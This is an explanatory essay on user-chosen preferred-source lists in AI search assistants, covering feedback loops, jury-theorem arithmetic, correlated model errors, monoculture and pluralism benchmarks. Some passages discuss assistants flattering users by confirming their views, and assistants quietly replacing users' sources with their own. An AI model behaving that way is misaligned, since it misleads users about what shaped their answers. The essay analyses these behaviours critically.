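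Greater certainty is a more consistent concern than more extreme views. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also became more confident that they had chosen well, but some of that confidence was justified because their accuracy improved on tasks with a right answer. Users can discount only the bias they expect, so someone used to a chatbot's compliments may allow for them and still not realise that their source list excludes the main counterargument.

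### Is overriding a user's list any better?

An assistant that ignores the user's list to avoid these problems also steers the user. Nobody can check most claims personally, so deciding whom to trust is a large part of making up one's own mind. An assistant that quietly replaces the user's sources with its own selection takes that decision away. Its selection isn't neutral, since models favour some names for poor reasons and licensing deals may affect which publishers appear. Replacing everyone's list with one default would also remove the differences between lists, which offer some protection against a monoculture.

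This argument is strongest for questions of faith and value. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat religious and value-based claims as a separate category because evidence may not be able to settle them. A Catholic who asks what the Church teaches about care for the dying has good reason to want Catholic sources. If the same person asks how often a treatment works, an answer adjusted to suit their faith would serve them badly, because their faith has no bearing on the success rate.

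A list of preferred sources also doesn't authorise an assistant to tell users that they are right. Few of Leung and Urminsky's participants wanted confirmation, and in their tests people rated broader results as just as useful and relevant as narrow ones. In a survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button. But people who express interest in a button may not use it, and Rathje's participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them on politics to ones that challenged them. People may want accurate information in general and still enjoy agreement when they get it.

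The hardest case is a user who trusts a source too much. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the user trusts the first source at 95%, but its record shows it is right only 60% of the time. If the second source still disagrees, the user's rating implies 93% confidence in the first source's claim, but the record implies 50%. If the assistant silently uses the user's rating, it presents roughly even odds as near certainty, while if it silently uses the record, it overrules the user without letting them object.

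The assistant can instead report what both sources claim and explain why the first may deserve less trust. The user then has the evidence and still decides. This works less well in politics, where people dispute the records themselves, so the assistant would need to show specific errors rather than just call an outlet unreliable. Jain and colleagues also suggest showing users which remembered details shaped an answer and letting them control how much it is personalised.

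Respect for autonomy is a good reason not to secretly override a user's list of preferred sources, but it doesn't justify sycophancy, because both keep users from knowing what shaped their answer. Users may still knowingly ask for one side. A student preparing for a debate might want only the best arguments for nuclear power from three sites that support it, and an assistant can supply them honestly. It becomes sycophantic if the student seems to hope those arguments settle the question and the assistant says they do for that reason.

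## Can source preferences lock themselves in over time?

A source preference is entrenched when it becomes harder to undo over time. A source list that narrows someone's reading isn't entrenched if they can delete it and get the old results back. Entrenchment requires a feedback loop in which the preference changes something else, such as the ranking or the number of outlets still in business, and that change strengthens the preference. Several such loops are possible, but for most of them the evidence covers only one step of the loop.

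### Do people click on favourites because they are favourites?

The simplest way a source preference could lock itself in is through clicks. If naming a favourite makes people click on it more, and the search engine learns from clicks, the favourite ranks higher and gets still more clicks. The main evidence for the first step is a figure from Google, which the company has worded in two ways. In December 2025, it wrote that people who pick a preferred source click to that site twice as much on average, and in May 2026 that people are twice as likely to click through to a preferred source.

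The December claim could be true even if readers were no more likely to follow each link. For example, if the feature doubles the number of links to a newspaper that a reader sees in Top Stories from 100 to 200 a year, and the reader still follows one in ten, clicks rise from 10 to 20. The May claim seems to be about the chance of following a link, but Google doesn't say what it compared that chance with. The comparison could be with the same site before the reader chose it, or with sites the reader never chose.

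If the comparison is with other sites, the feature may have done nothing, because people choose sites they already like. A reader who follows 10% of links to a local paper and 5% of links to other sites is twice as likely to click on the paper's links before changing any settings. A before-and-after comparison would be better, but people may pick a site just as their interest in it is growing, for instance during an election.

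The figure also can't show how people treat a badge in an AI answer. Google first gave it when the source-preference feature existed only in Top Stories, and repeated it on the day the feature reached AI Mode and AI Overviews.

Google could measure the effect by withholding the badge and the boost from a random half of the people who have chosen a site. Publishers can't run this experiment. Google now gives them click data for its AI features and their share of AI impressions (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*), but to isolate the effect of favourites, they would also need those clicks split by whether the reader had chosen the site.

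### What happens if the ranking copies the clicks?

Suppose the doubling is real. A site supplies 20% of the links a reader sees and gets 20% of the reader's clicks. The reader makes it a favourite and becomes twice as likely to follow each of its links. The odds that a click goes to the site rise from 1:4 to 2:4, which is a share of 33%. In general, a site with a share s of the links gets this share of the clicks:

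2s ÷ (1 + s)

The site's share of clicks in later rounds depends on how the search engine ranks links. The table shows this share under three ranking rules. In the last column, the search engine reserves 20% of links for sites the reader has not chosen and divides the other 80% among all sites according to the previous round's clicks.

| Round | Ranking ignores clicks | Ranking copies clicks | Ranking copies clicks, with a 20% reserve |
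|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 33% | 80% | 57% |
| Long run | 33% | 100% | 75% |

With a reserve of r, the favourite's long-run share of clicks is (1 − 2r) ÷ (1 − r). A reserve of 40% holds that share at 33%, the same as if the ranking ignored clicks. A reserve of 50% or more would eventually reduce the share to zero, which would defeat the purpose of letting people choose.

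Suppose the reader removes the favourite after round 3. If the ranking ignores clicks, the site drops back to 20% immediately. If the ranking copies clicks, it still reflects the removed preference. The site supplies 67% of the links by then, and it keeps that share indefinitely because the reader follows its links at the ordinary rate. With the reserve, the site would drift back towards 20% if the search engine divided the reserved links in the original proportions.

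The effect also depends on whose clicks the ranking uses. If each reader's clicks affect only their own results, the loop narrows the range of sources that reader sees without changing anyone else's results. Pooling everyone's clicks gradually turns one group's favourites into the default for all readers. When only one reader in ten has chosen the site, its share of all clicks in this model passes 50% in round 19 instead of reaching it in round 2. By then, however, the site also supplies about half of the links shown to people who never chose it.

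No published evidence shows that Google's ranking treats clicks on favourites this way. Real rankings also depend on relevance and freshness, so pure copying is an extreme case. AI answers may also generate too few clicks for a strong feedback loop. *A 2026 study of search behavior* (Kalau, 2026) reports that 68% of Google searches end without a click.

Recommender systems, which suggest videos or products based on past behaviour, offer the closest real comparison. Surveying that research in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues cite randomised trials, observational studies and simulations in which repeated recommendations produced echo chambers. They also cite studies that found the opposite, and systematic reviews that reached no definite conclusion. Gradual narrowing in particular has had little direct testing, according to Kiddle, Kroon and colleagues (2026), in *Do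 news access pathways moderate filter bubbles?*

### How a site becomes a favourite

Publishers have a strong reason to get readers to select them as preferred sources, and Google's button for publishers' pages lets them do so without losing the reader. According to PPC Land, the button returns people to the same place on the page, which Google's settings did not do. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026), an article about AI answers becoming narrower, opens with a request to add Axios as a preferred source.

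A button on a popular site reaches more people. If 1% of visitors press it, 10,000 people choose a site with a million visitors and ten choose a site with a thousand. This alone would only reproduce each site's existing share of the audience. The gap widens if being chosen brings a site more visits and those visits lead more people to choose it. That again depends on how much of the twofold figure is causal.

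Favorites carries a reader's choices from one product to another, so the reader encounters the chosen sites more often. This gives the reader more chances to form a habit, but it may also give them more chances to notice an unwanted favourite and remove it. Google publishes no figures on how often people edit their lists, so there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

Writers in the search industry have a different complaint, that readers can't choose a site they have never heard of. Search Engine Journal's *Preferred Sources & AI Mode Are Creating Filter Bubbles* makes this complaint in reply to Barry Adams, who had argued that Google was building an "audience loyalty ecosystem" and described how publishers could benefit from it. The article accepts that people deliberately choose their favourites, rather than having an algorithm choose for them, but objects that several features help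 the same established publishers. To get a Search profile, a page on Google that gathers a publisher's or creator's work, a site needs at least 100,000 followers on YouTube, Instagram or X, or 300,000 on TikTok. A publisher also needs paying subscribers before it can link their subscriptions to Google accounts.

A new site can still reach people in other ways, such as publishing original research that established outlets cite, sending its writers on podcasts or building a following on social media. But being cited by a favourite helps a site less than being one, since the reader may see its findings without learning its name.

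The complaint has two obvious replies. First, Osborn wrote at the launch that users could change their selections at any time and would still see other sites. Second, people had chosen more than 345,000 different sites by May 2026, which suggests that their choices aren't limited to well-known ones.

The count shows that many small sites have at least one supporter, but it doesn't measure how concentrated the choices are, and it can grow even if concentration stays the same. If ten outlets shared almost 97% of 10 million choices and each of the other sites had exactly one, the effective number of favourites would be about 11. Adding another 255,000 sites with one choice each would barely change that number.

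To test for entrenchment, Google would have to publish the distribution at several dates, along with the share of new choices that go to sites few people had chosen before. If that share held steady as more people used the feature, the discovery complaint would look much weaker.

### What happens to the outlets left out?

The hardest loop to reverse would be the one that reduces an outlet's income. Fewer visits mean less income and then less reporting, which leaves assistants with less of the outlet's work to find and cite. An outlet that readers stop visiting may eventually stop publishing, and users could then no longer add it to their preferred sources.

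Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's fall, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat cited in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that total US traffic to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. However, that comparison starts in the month of a presidential election, when news traffic is unusually high.

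Small publishers seem to have suffered more. Kalau reports that they lost 60% of their referral traffic in two years, and notes that they usually lack the apps and subscriber lists that help large outlets absorb such a loss. The difference in traffic loss may be smaller than it looks. If Chartbeat's publishers lost about 20% in one year and 40% in the next, they kept 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of their referrals, a two-year loss of 52%. The 60% and 52% figures may also cover different dates and kinds of traffic.

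Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reports that direct visits to publishers' sites grew while search and Discover traffic fell. This helps outlets with loyal readers but could narrow what those readers see. Kiddle and colleagues note that search and social media generally expose people to more varied news than going directly to a site does.

The later steps have less evidence. Reuters Institute's *Your AI butler will serve you "factslop"* argues that when people read AI answers without clicking through to the sources, this harms the newsrooms that language models depend on. That is plausible, but falling traffic doesn't show how much reporting has disappeared, or that assistants now cite fewer outlets as a result. The traffic figures also don't separate the effect of AI answers from other causes, or measure the effect of source lists. Lists might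 protect a small outlet with devoted readers while taking visits from one with only occasional readers.

### Can people and AI models confirm each other's mistakes?

Clicks and traffic affect which sources people see. Another feedback loop involves beliefs, because people learn from a model and the model learns from people. Qiu and colleagues' lock-in hypothesis predicts that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

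In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each person takes a noisy measurement, reports a belief to the AI and hears the AI's summary of everyone's beliefs. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means that the other's belief counts as much as one's own. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier reports. They therefore count their own views twice and report the result to the AI, which soon includes it in another summary.

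Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old beliefs by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is 1 or less, the estimates converge on the truth. If it is greater than 1, they do so with probability zero, because early errors gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them. With 100 people, the product reaches 1 at 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, so weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in.

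The threshold looks less alarming if the AI divides its attention among its users. If it gives each of the N − 1 people a weight of 1 ÷ (N − 1), the product is λ₂, and lock-in occurs only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow. The people in their model also never talk to one another, and the AI has no evidence of its own, so in practice fact-checking and independent research could weaken the loop. Finally, the theorem doesn't give the size of the error, so a population that settled very close to the truth would still count as locked in.

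The researchers then simulated the process in ordinary language, using GPT-4.1 Nano to play 100 people and the authority they consulted. The starting opinions came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the simulated people converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence during the simulation. The result shows how lock-in could happen among simulated people with those instructions, but it doesn't measure how often lock-in happens among real people.

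Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. At each of the three model updates with enough data, the trend turned downwards.

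A further analysis of the most active users, which allowed for differences between them, gave less clear results. All six versions estimated a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. The data also show what people typed, which may differ from what they believed. For example, someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for homework will mention fewer political ideas even if they still hold the same ones.

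This work doesn't involve websites, but a similar loop could affect default source preferences. If a company trained its assistant on which links users chose, and users mostly chose from links the assistant had shown them, the company could mistake the assistant's influence for independent approval. Personal lists wouldn't necessarily prevent lock-in. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising a model replaces one echo chamber for all users with a small one for each, though small ones are less likely to spread the same error to everyone.

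Wright's study was partly motivated by the worry of knowledge collapse, which Peterson, quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), describes as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. This can happen without anyone adopting a false belief. If AI is easier to use than alternatives such as libraries, people may stop looking for whatever it leaves out, even though that knowledge still exists. A source list could slow this if it sent readers to specialist sites that the default would miss, or speed it up if everyone listed the same few sites.

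A separate model predicts a collapse as AI agents replace human work that would have added to shared knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) concludes that this collapse, too, depends on how strongly people cut back their own effort in response to AI, which the model's creators did not measure. The paper also criticises their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge, which has become increasingly hard to defend.

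*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Collins et al., 2026) describes simulations in which people could learn for themselves or copy an AI that tracked the population's average. Copying took little effort, but it left the population no better off in the long run unless people relearned for themselves after a copied answer failed. This suggests that people are less likely to get locked into a source list if they notice when an answer turns out wrong. Errors are easier to notice in a restaurant recommendation than in a claim about foreign policy.

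Articles can also feed a model's earlier answers back to it. Axios reports simulations by the consultancy Graphite in which AI search models that drew on AI-generated pages became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films, then writes the article without AI. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, but an assistant that later cites it is partly citing an earlier AI answer. The same thing happens without AI when writers all rely on Google's top results, though more slowly and at greater cost. A reader could therefore choose ten carefully edited human publications as preferred sources and still receive the assistant's default choices through them.

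## When is relying on few sources a mistake, and when is it sensible?

Relying on few sources is a mistake when other sources would have caught their errors. The classic way to work out when that happens is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a paper on opinion leaders, notes that the original theorem also assumes that all voters are equally competent and do not influence one another.

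If three independent sources are each right with probability p, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

The table applies this reasoning to a reader who believes whatever most of the sources report.

| Sources | How often the reader is right |
|---|---|
| Three independent sources, each right 80% of the time | 89.6% |
| Three such sources that all copy one report | 80% |
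| Three such sources that copy one report half the time | 84.8% |
| Five independent sources, each right 80% of the time | 94.2% |
| One source that is right 92% of the time | 92% |
| That source plus two independent ones, each right 60% of the time | 80.2% |

A single very good source is more reliable than the majority view of three decent ones, but less reliable than that of five. Adding two weak sources to the very good one does harm if the majority decides, because they can outvote it. A reader who weighed the sources by their reliability would avoid this, since two sources that are each right 60% of the time are too weak to overrule one that is right 92% of the time. Their disagreement would still be useful, because it would lower the reader's confidence in the better source's answer from 92% to 84%. When sources are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority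 less reliable. If three independent sources are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

Readers usually can't see whether their sources are independent. If three sources are each right 80% of the time and all agree, their shared answer is right 98.5% of the time if they are independent, but only 80% of the time if they are copies of one another. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether its advisers are all correct or all wrong.

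### AI models often make the same mistakes

Someone who checks an answer with a second assistant is relying on the two to have different weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did accurate models from different companies with different designs. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be the same across models.

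Random choice is a low bar, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people fall for them too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, provides a comparison with people. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

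k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In the main test, the correlation between the models' errors (φ) was 0.391, which made nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Across three tests the range was 2.2 to 2.5, while panels of ten people were equivalent to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8. When all nine models agreed in the main test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using only one model from each family did not help.

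A vote among models with shared weaknesses can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested three models on stock-market predictions and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.96. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a typical single model. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been right 64.9% of the time.

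When every model on a panel is wrong, no voting rule can produce the right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 17 problems in a mathematics set, or 5.2% of it. That was more than twice the rate predicted from how often pairs of models failed together, though the exact figure is uncertain with so few problems.

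These studies measured models' own answers, not the reliability of the websites they cite, so they provide evidence about shared defaults but little evidence about source lists. Chen's limit still applies to lists, however. If all the sites on a list rely on one mistaken report, an assistant can't recover the truth from them, however it weighs them.

### When a better tool leaves everyone worse off

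In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, two firms can each do best by using a shared algorithm, even though both would hire better people if neither used it. Their theorem also requires that the firm hiring second does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. If one firm uses it, the other does better with its own evaluator, because an independent opinion is more useful than a repeated one. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where the second firm does equally well with either. But a firm using a human evaluator would do better if its rival also used one, because the rival would then be less accurate. So both firms would do better if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than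 that, each firm strictly prefers it, even though both would still do better if neither used it.

The loss can be small. It was about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, which had three candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* proves that firms that each pursue their own interest still achieve at least half of the best possible total value, provided that candidates' values can't be negative and the advice tends to rank any two candidates correctly.

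The theorem is also a weak argument against sharing a source of facts. The firms lose out because they can't both hire the same person, but any number of readers can rely on the most accurate newspaper's coverage of a war without making it less useful to one another. The theorem applies better when people compete to act on the same answer, such as when an assistant recommends the same small restaurant to everyone in town.

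In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the latter a co-author of the original theorem, argue more generally that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. In their simulations, separate algorithms led to better hiring than one equally good shared algorithm, but a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best. By analogy, an assistant that draws on many independent reports could give everyone the same answer and still be more reliable than any individual's favourite newspaper. But somebody has to keep producing the independent reports, and Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that collecting all the separate judgements may be too expensive in practice.

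### Communities that settle too early

Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it can stop people from trying alternatives. Suppose doctors know that an old treatment works for 50% of patients, but don't know that a new one works for 60%. They try the new one on ten patients and drop it if fewer than five recover. About 17% of the time, chance alone will lead them to drop the better treatment. If all doctors rely on one such trial and it fails, nobody uses the new treatment again, so no further evidence can correct the mistake.

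If four groups of doctors each run their own trial and don't share results, the chance that all four drop the better treatment is less than one in a thousand. But on average one group in six will drop it, and its patients will get the worse treatment until the groups share their results. If the groups pooled all 40 patients before deciding, the chance of dropping the better treatment would be about 7%.

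Hedden and Raghavan prove a similar result for people who always choose whichever of two options has done better so far. Over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely than one group that shares everything to produce the evidence needed to identify the better option. The advantage shrinks if some people experiment. Google, for example, sometimes shows results it rates lower in order to learn about them. An assistant that always used the same trusted sites could not discover a better new site this way.

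The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this kind of model to study scientific communities. His simulated scientists chose between two methods and updated their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they were connected to. Communities were more reliable when each scientist saw only some of the results, because they kept testing both methods for longer. Strong initial beliefs had a similar effect. But when scientists had both strong initial beliefs and limited information, they never agreed on the better method. Zollman concluded that a community needs to stay diverse for a while and then reach agreement.

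His historical example was the stomach ulcer. In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported that bacteria couldn't live in the human stomach. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. On the usual account, his study led researchers to abandon the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980. They won a Nobel Prize for their work in 2005.

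That history is now in doubt. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) analysed papers from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. It concludes that the case doesn't show that sharing too much information is harmful, and that other historical examples of such harm may be hard to find. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that maintaining diversity can also delay agreement on a theory that works. Other philosophers who re-examined the network models concluded that reducing communication is poor advice for real communities.

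Source lists could preserve a range of ideas by giving people different evidence. But a user who sees only a few sites and trusts them completely is like Zollman's stubborn scientists, and may never give up a mistaken view.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) give a well-known argument for diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, each problem solver improves a solution until they get stuck, and then another takes over. A random team can beat a team of the best individuals because the best tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places.

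The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated their models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models can't reliably show when. Part of the difficulty is that the simulated problems were random, so skill counted for little because a good solution gave no clue to where a better one might be. In later simulations with more orderly problems, teams of the best individuals did better than diverse teams, although diverse teams regained the advantage under some conditions, such as when there were more methods to choose from.

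Even where the result holds, it applies better to some questions than to others. The problem solvers in the model can always tell when a new solution improves on the old one. Someone fixing a computer can too, by trying each suggestion, so advice from ten forums may help. Someone reading ten conflicting reports of a casualty figure can't test them this way, so the extra reports help only if they are reasonably reliable.

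### Why a short list can be the better choice

For many medical and scientific questions, one page can summarise a lot of independent evidence. A Cochrane review may combine dozens of trials, the kind of pooling that did best in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations. Citing ten health blogs alongside it would increase the number of outlets without adding any trials. A review can still be wrong if it is out of date or its trials share a flaw, so a second good review is worth having.

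A short list also protects against sites that imitate news outlets. Khan and colleagues warned that a model could rely on an impostor because its name resembles a familiar one. A list that accepts only a newspaper's exact web address excludes a copy whose address differs by one letter, and the user has to check the address only once.

Propaganda is the clearest case in which more variety can do harm, because opening a website costs much less than reporting a story. Suppose an assistant reports the majority view of five independent newspapers, each right 80% of the time. It is right 94% of the time. Then a propagandist opens six sites that all repeat the same falsehood. If the assistant counts every site equally, its effective number of outlets rises from 5 to 11, and its answer is always wrong. If it recognises that the six sites have one owner, counts them as one source and breaks ties at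 random, it is right 84% of the time, and it gets back to 94% only by leaving them out.

A rule that every answer must include a dissenting source would also reward such campaigns, because a propagandist could supply dissent on any subject. ChatGPT cited propaganda sites when researchers asked it for a broader mix of sources.

### Informed disagreement and unreliable sources

An assistant that leaves out bad sources also risks leaving out people who disagree for good reasons. Dissent alone doesn't show whether a source is bad or has good reasons to disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often good, independent advisers would appear divided. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent about 61% of the time. A few dissenters are therefore normal even when the evidence is clear.

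An assistant should be less confident in a majority view when the vote is close. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. Presenting an 18–2 split as an even debate, however, would mislead the user.

The pattern of dissent across many questions can also help distinguish independent mistakes from copying or coordination. If sources make mistakes independently, different ones will be in the minority on different questions. If the same group of sites dissents whenever a particular government is criticised, and often in the same words, copying or coordination is a more likely explanation than chance. But this test alone isn't enough to reject a source, because economists who share an unusual theory would also dissent together on many questions.

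How dissenters use evidence also helps distinguish informed critics from unreliable sites. Informed critics usually accept most of the same facts as their opponents, explain why they read them differently and can name a result that would change their minds. Their record on questions since settled is also relevant. An unreliable site may invent facts, leave errors uncorrected or move to a new claim when the old one fails. An outlet's size or popularity doesn't determine whether it passes these tests.

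Some disagreements are about values rather than facts. The jury theorem assumes that there is a right answer, but people can agree on everything a new airport would do and still disagree about whether the jobs are worth the noise. Leaving out the minority view on that question hides a position that many informed people hold and can't make the answer more accurate.

### When lists help a reader but harm the public

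A source list improves a person's beliefs if its sites are more reliable on the question than those the assistant would otherwise use. This is most likely when the user chose the sites for their track record, not their conclusions, and when the list applies only to subjects the sites know well. A list of several sites should include some that do their own reporting or research. The user also needs some way to learn that a site has become unreliable, such as an occasional outside source or a prediction that can be checked.

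A list can meet all these conditions and still make a public's decisions worse. Suppose a country votes on a question that has a right answer. Its citizens are divided equally among nine independent sources, each right 80% of the time, and vote as their source suggests. The majority is then right 98% of the time. If everyone switches to one source that is right 92% of the time, each citizen is better informed, but the majority is also right only 92% of the time, so the country makes the wrong choice about four times as often.

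As in the hiring model, each person gains by switching to the shared source, whatever the others do, because one vote hardly affects the result. Unlike the firms, the citizens end up with better beliefs. Only their collective decisions get worse, so a shared source would still be better for private questions, such as how much of a medicine to take.

Variety helps the country only if the sources are good enough. If each of the nine sources were right 55% of the time, the majority would be right only 62% of the time, far less often than with the single good source. Many different lists of poor sources can therefore also harm a public.

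Once more than half of voters follow one source, the majority is exactly as reliable as that source, whatever everyone else reads. Personal lists would lead to this only if most people chose the same source, or if the sites they chose relied on the same reports. A default shared by the leading assistants could lead to it without anyone choosing a source.

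## How could an assistant respect a user's sources and still show other views?

An assistant can follow a user's list of trusted sites and still report views those sites omit. A user who names trusted sites is telling the assistant where to look, usually without asking it to leave out other views. How much the assistant should add depends on what the user wanted from the list.

### What kind of answer does a source list call for?

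Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which an AI model can be pluralistic, meaning able to represent people with different values and perspectives:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
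- Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton answer would cover the options of expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions and keeping current access. A steerable model told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility would reason consistently from that priority. If 50% of residents favoured the first option, 30% the second and 20% the third, a distributional model asked many times would give the three answers in those proportions.

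Distributional pluralism can preserve diversity across a population without exposing any individual to more views. If each resident asks once and gets one of the three answers, all three positions reach the city, but each resident sees only one. Wu and Bodhwani also show that a model can match overall opinion while making large errors about the groups within a population. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other favour a proposal. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts 50% support overall.

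A source list is closest to a request for steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) puts personalisation in this category because it steers a model towards one user's values. But a list names sources rather than values, and someone who lists PubMed presumably wants medical research whatever it concludes. The right treatment also depends on the question. Steering is enough when a user asks, "What do my sources say about car-free streets?" If the user asks, "Should the city expand its car-free streets?" and the listed sites all take one side, a good answer also needs some Overton pluralism, which means presenting other reasonable views.

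Models differ in how far anyone can steer them. *POW* (2025) mapped the political positions that 27 models would express. The models covered between 1% and 67% of the map, and only seven covered more than half. A model with a narrow range might summarise a user's sources badly even when it has the right pages.

Overton pluralism depends on deciding which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if evidence can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A false claim could therefore count as reasonable just because it is popular, although the definition allows for extra restrictions. They warn that a badly defined window of reasonable answers could lead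 to false balance, and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has.

### How many views do answers cover now?

Researchers have paid less attention to Overton pluralism than to the other two kinds. Of the 38 entries in Wu and Bodhwani's classification of earlier work, 18 concern distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and 4 Overton pluralism.

The most detailed Overton benchmark comes from Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each person three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote down their own view, rated how well each of eight models' answers represented it on a scale of 1 to 5, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it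 give the answer an average rating of at least 4:

coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints found

On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. The same answer would score 0.66 if each viewpoint were weighted by the share of participants who held it.

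Without weighting, the models scored 0.35 to 0.41. Covering one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17, so the answers included more than one viewpoint on average but left out most viewpoints. The score rose to 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models included it. Asking a second assistant should therefore help, but a reader would have to read all eight answers to get the full gain and would still miss about three in ten viewpoints.

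These scores may be somewhat harsh. On the weighted version, the models averaged 0.48, below the 0.52 they would have scored by satisfying only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that people who share a view often disagree about whether an answer represents it. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones.

Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores, but each test replaced the ratings for only one model and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which makes a high correlation much easier to get. Comparing all eight human scores with the eight predictions gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranked seventh in the human ratings but first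 in Gemini's predictions. Training an assistant to raise the automated score therefore might not make people feel any better represented.

Another benchmark, *PerSpectra*, tests related skills using 3,810 arguments on 100 controversial topics, drawn from the debate site Kialo and expanded with material from Reddit. One of its tasks is to count the distinct opinions in a set of arguments, so a model has to recognise when several reworded arguments make the same point. However, according to *PERSPECTRA* (2026), some of the Reddit material is only loosely relevant, and people checked only part of the collection.

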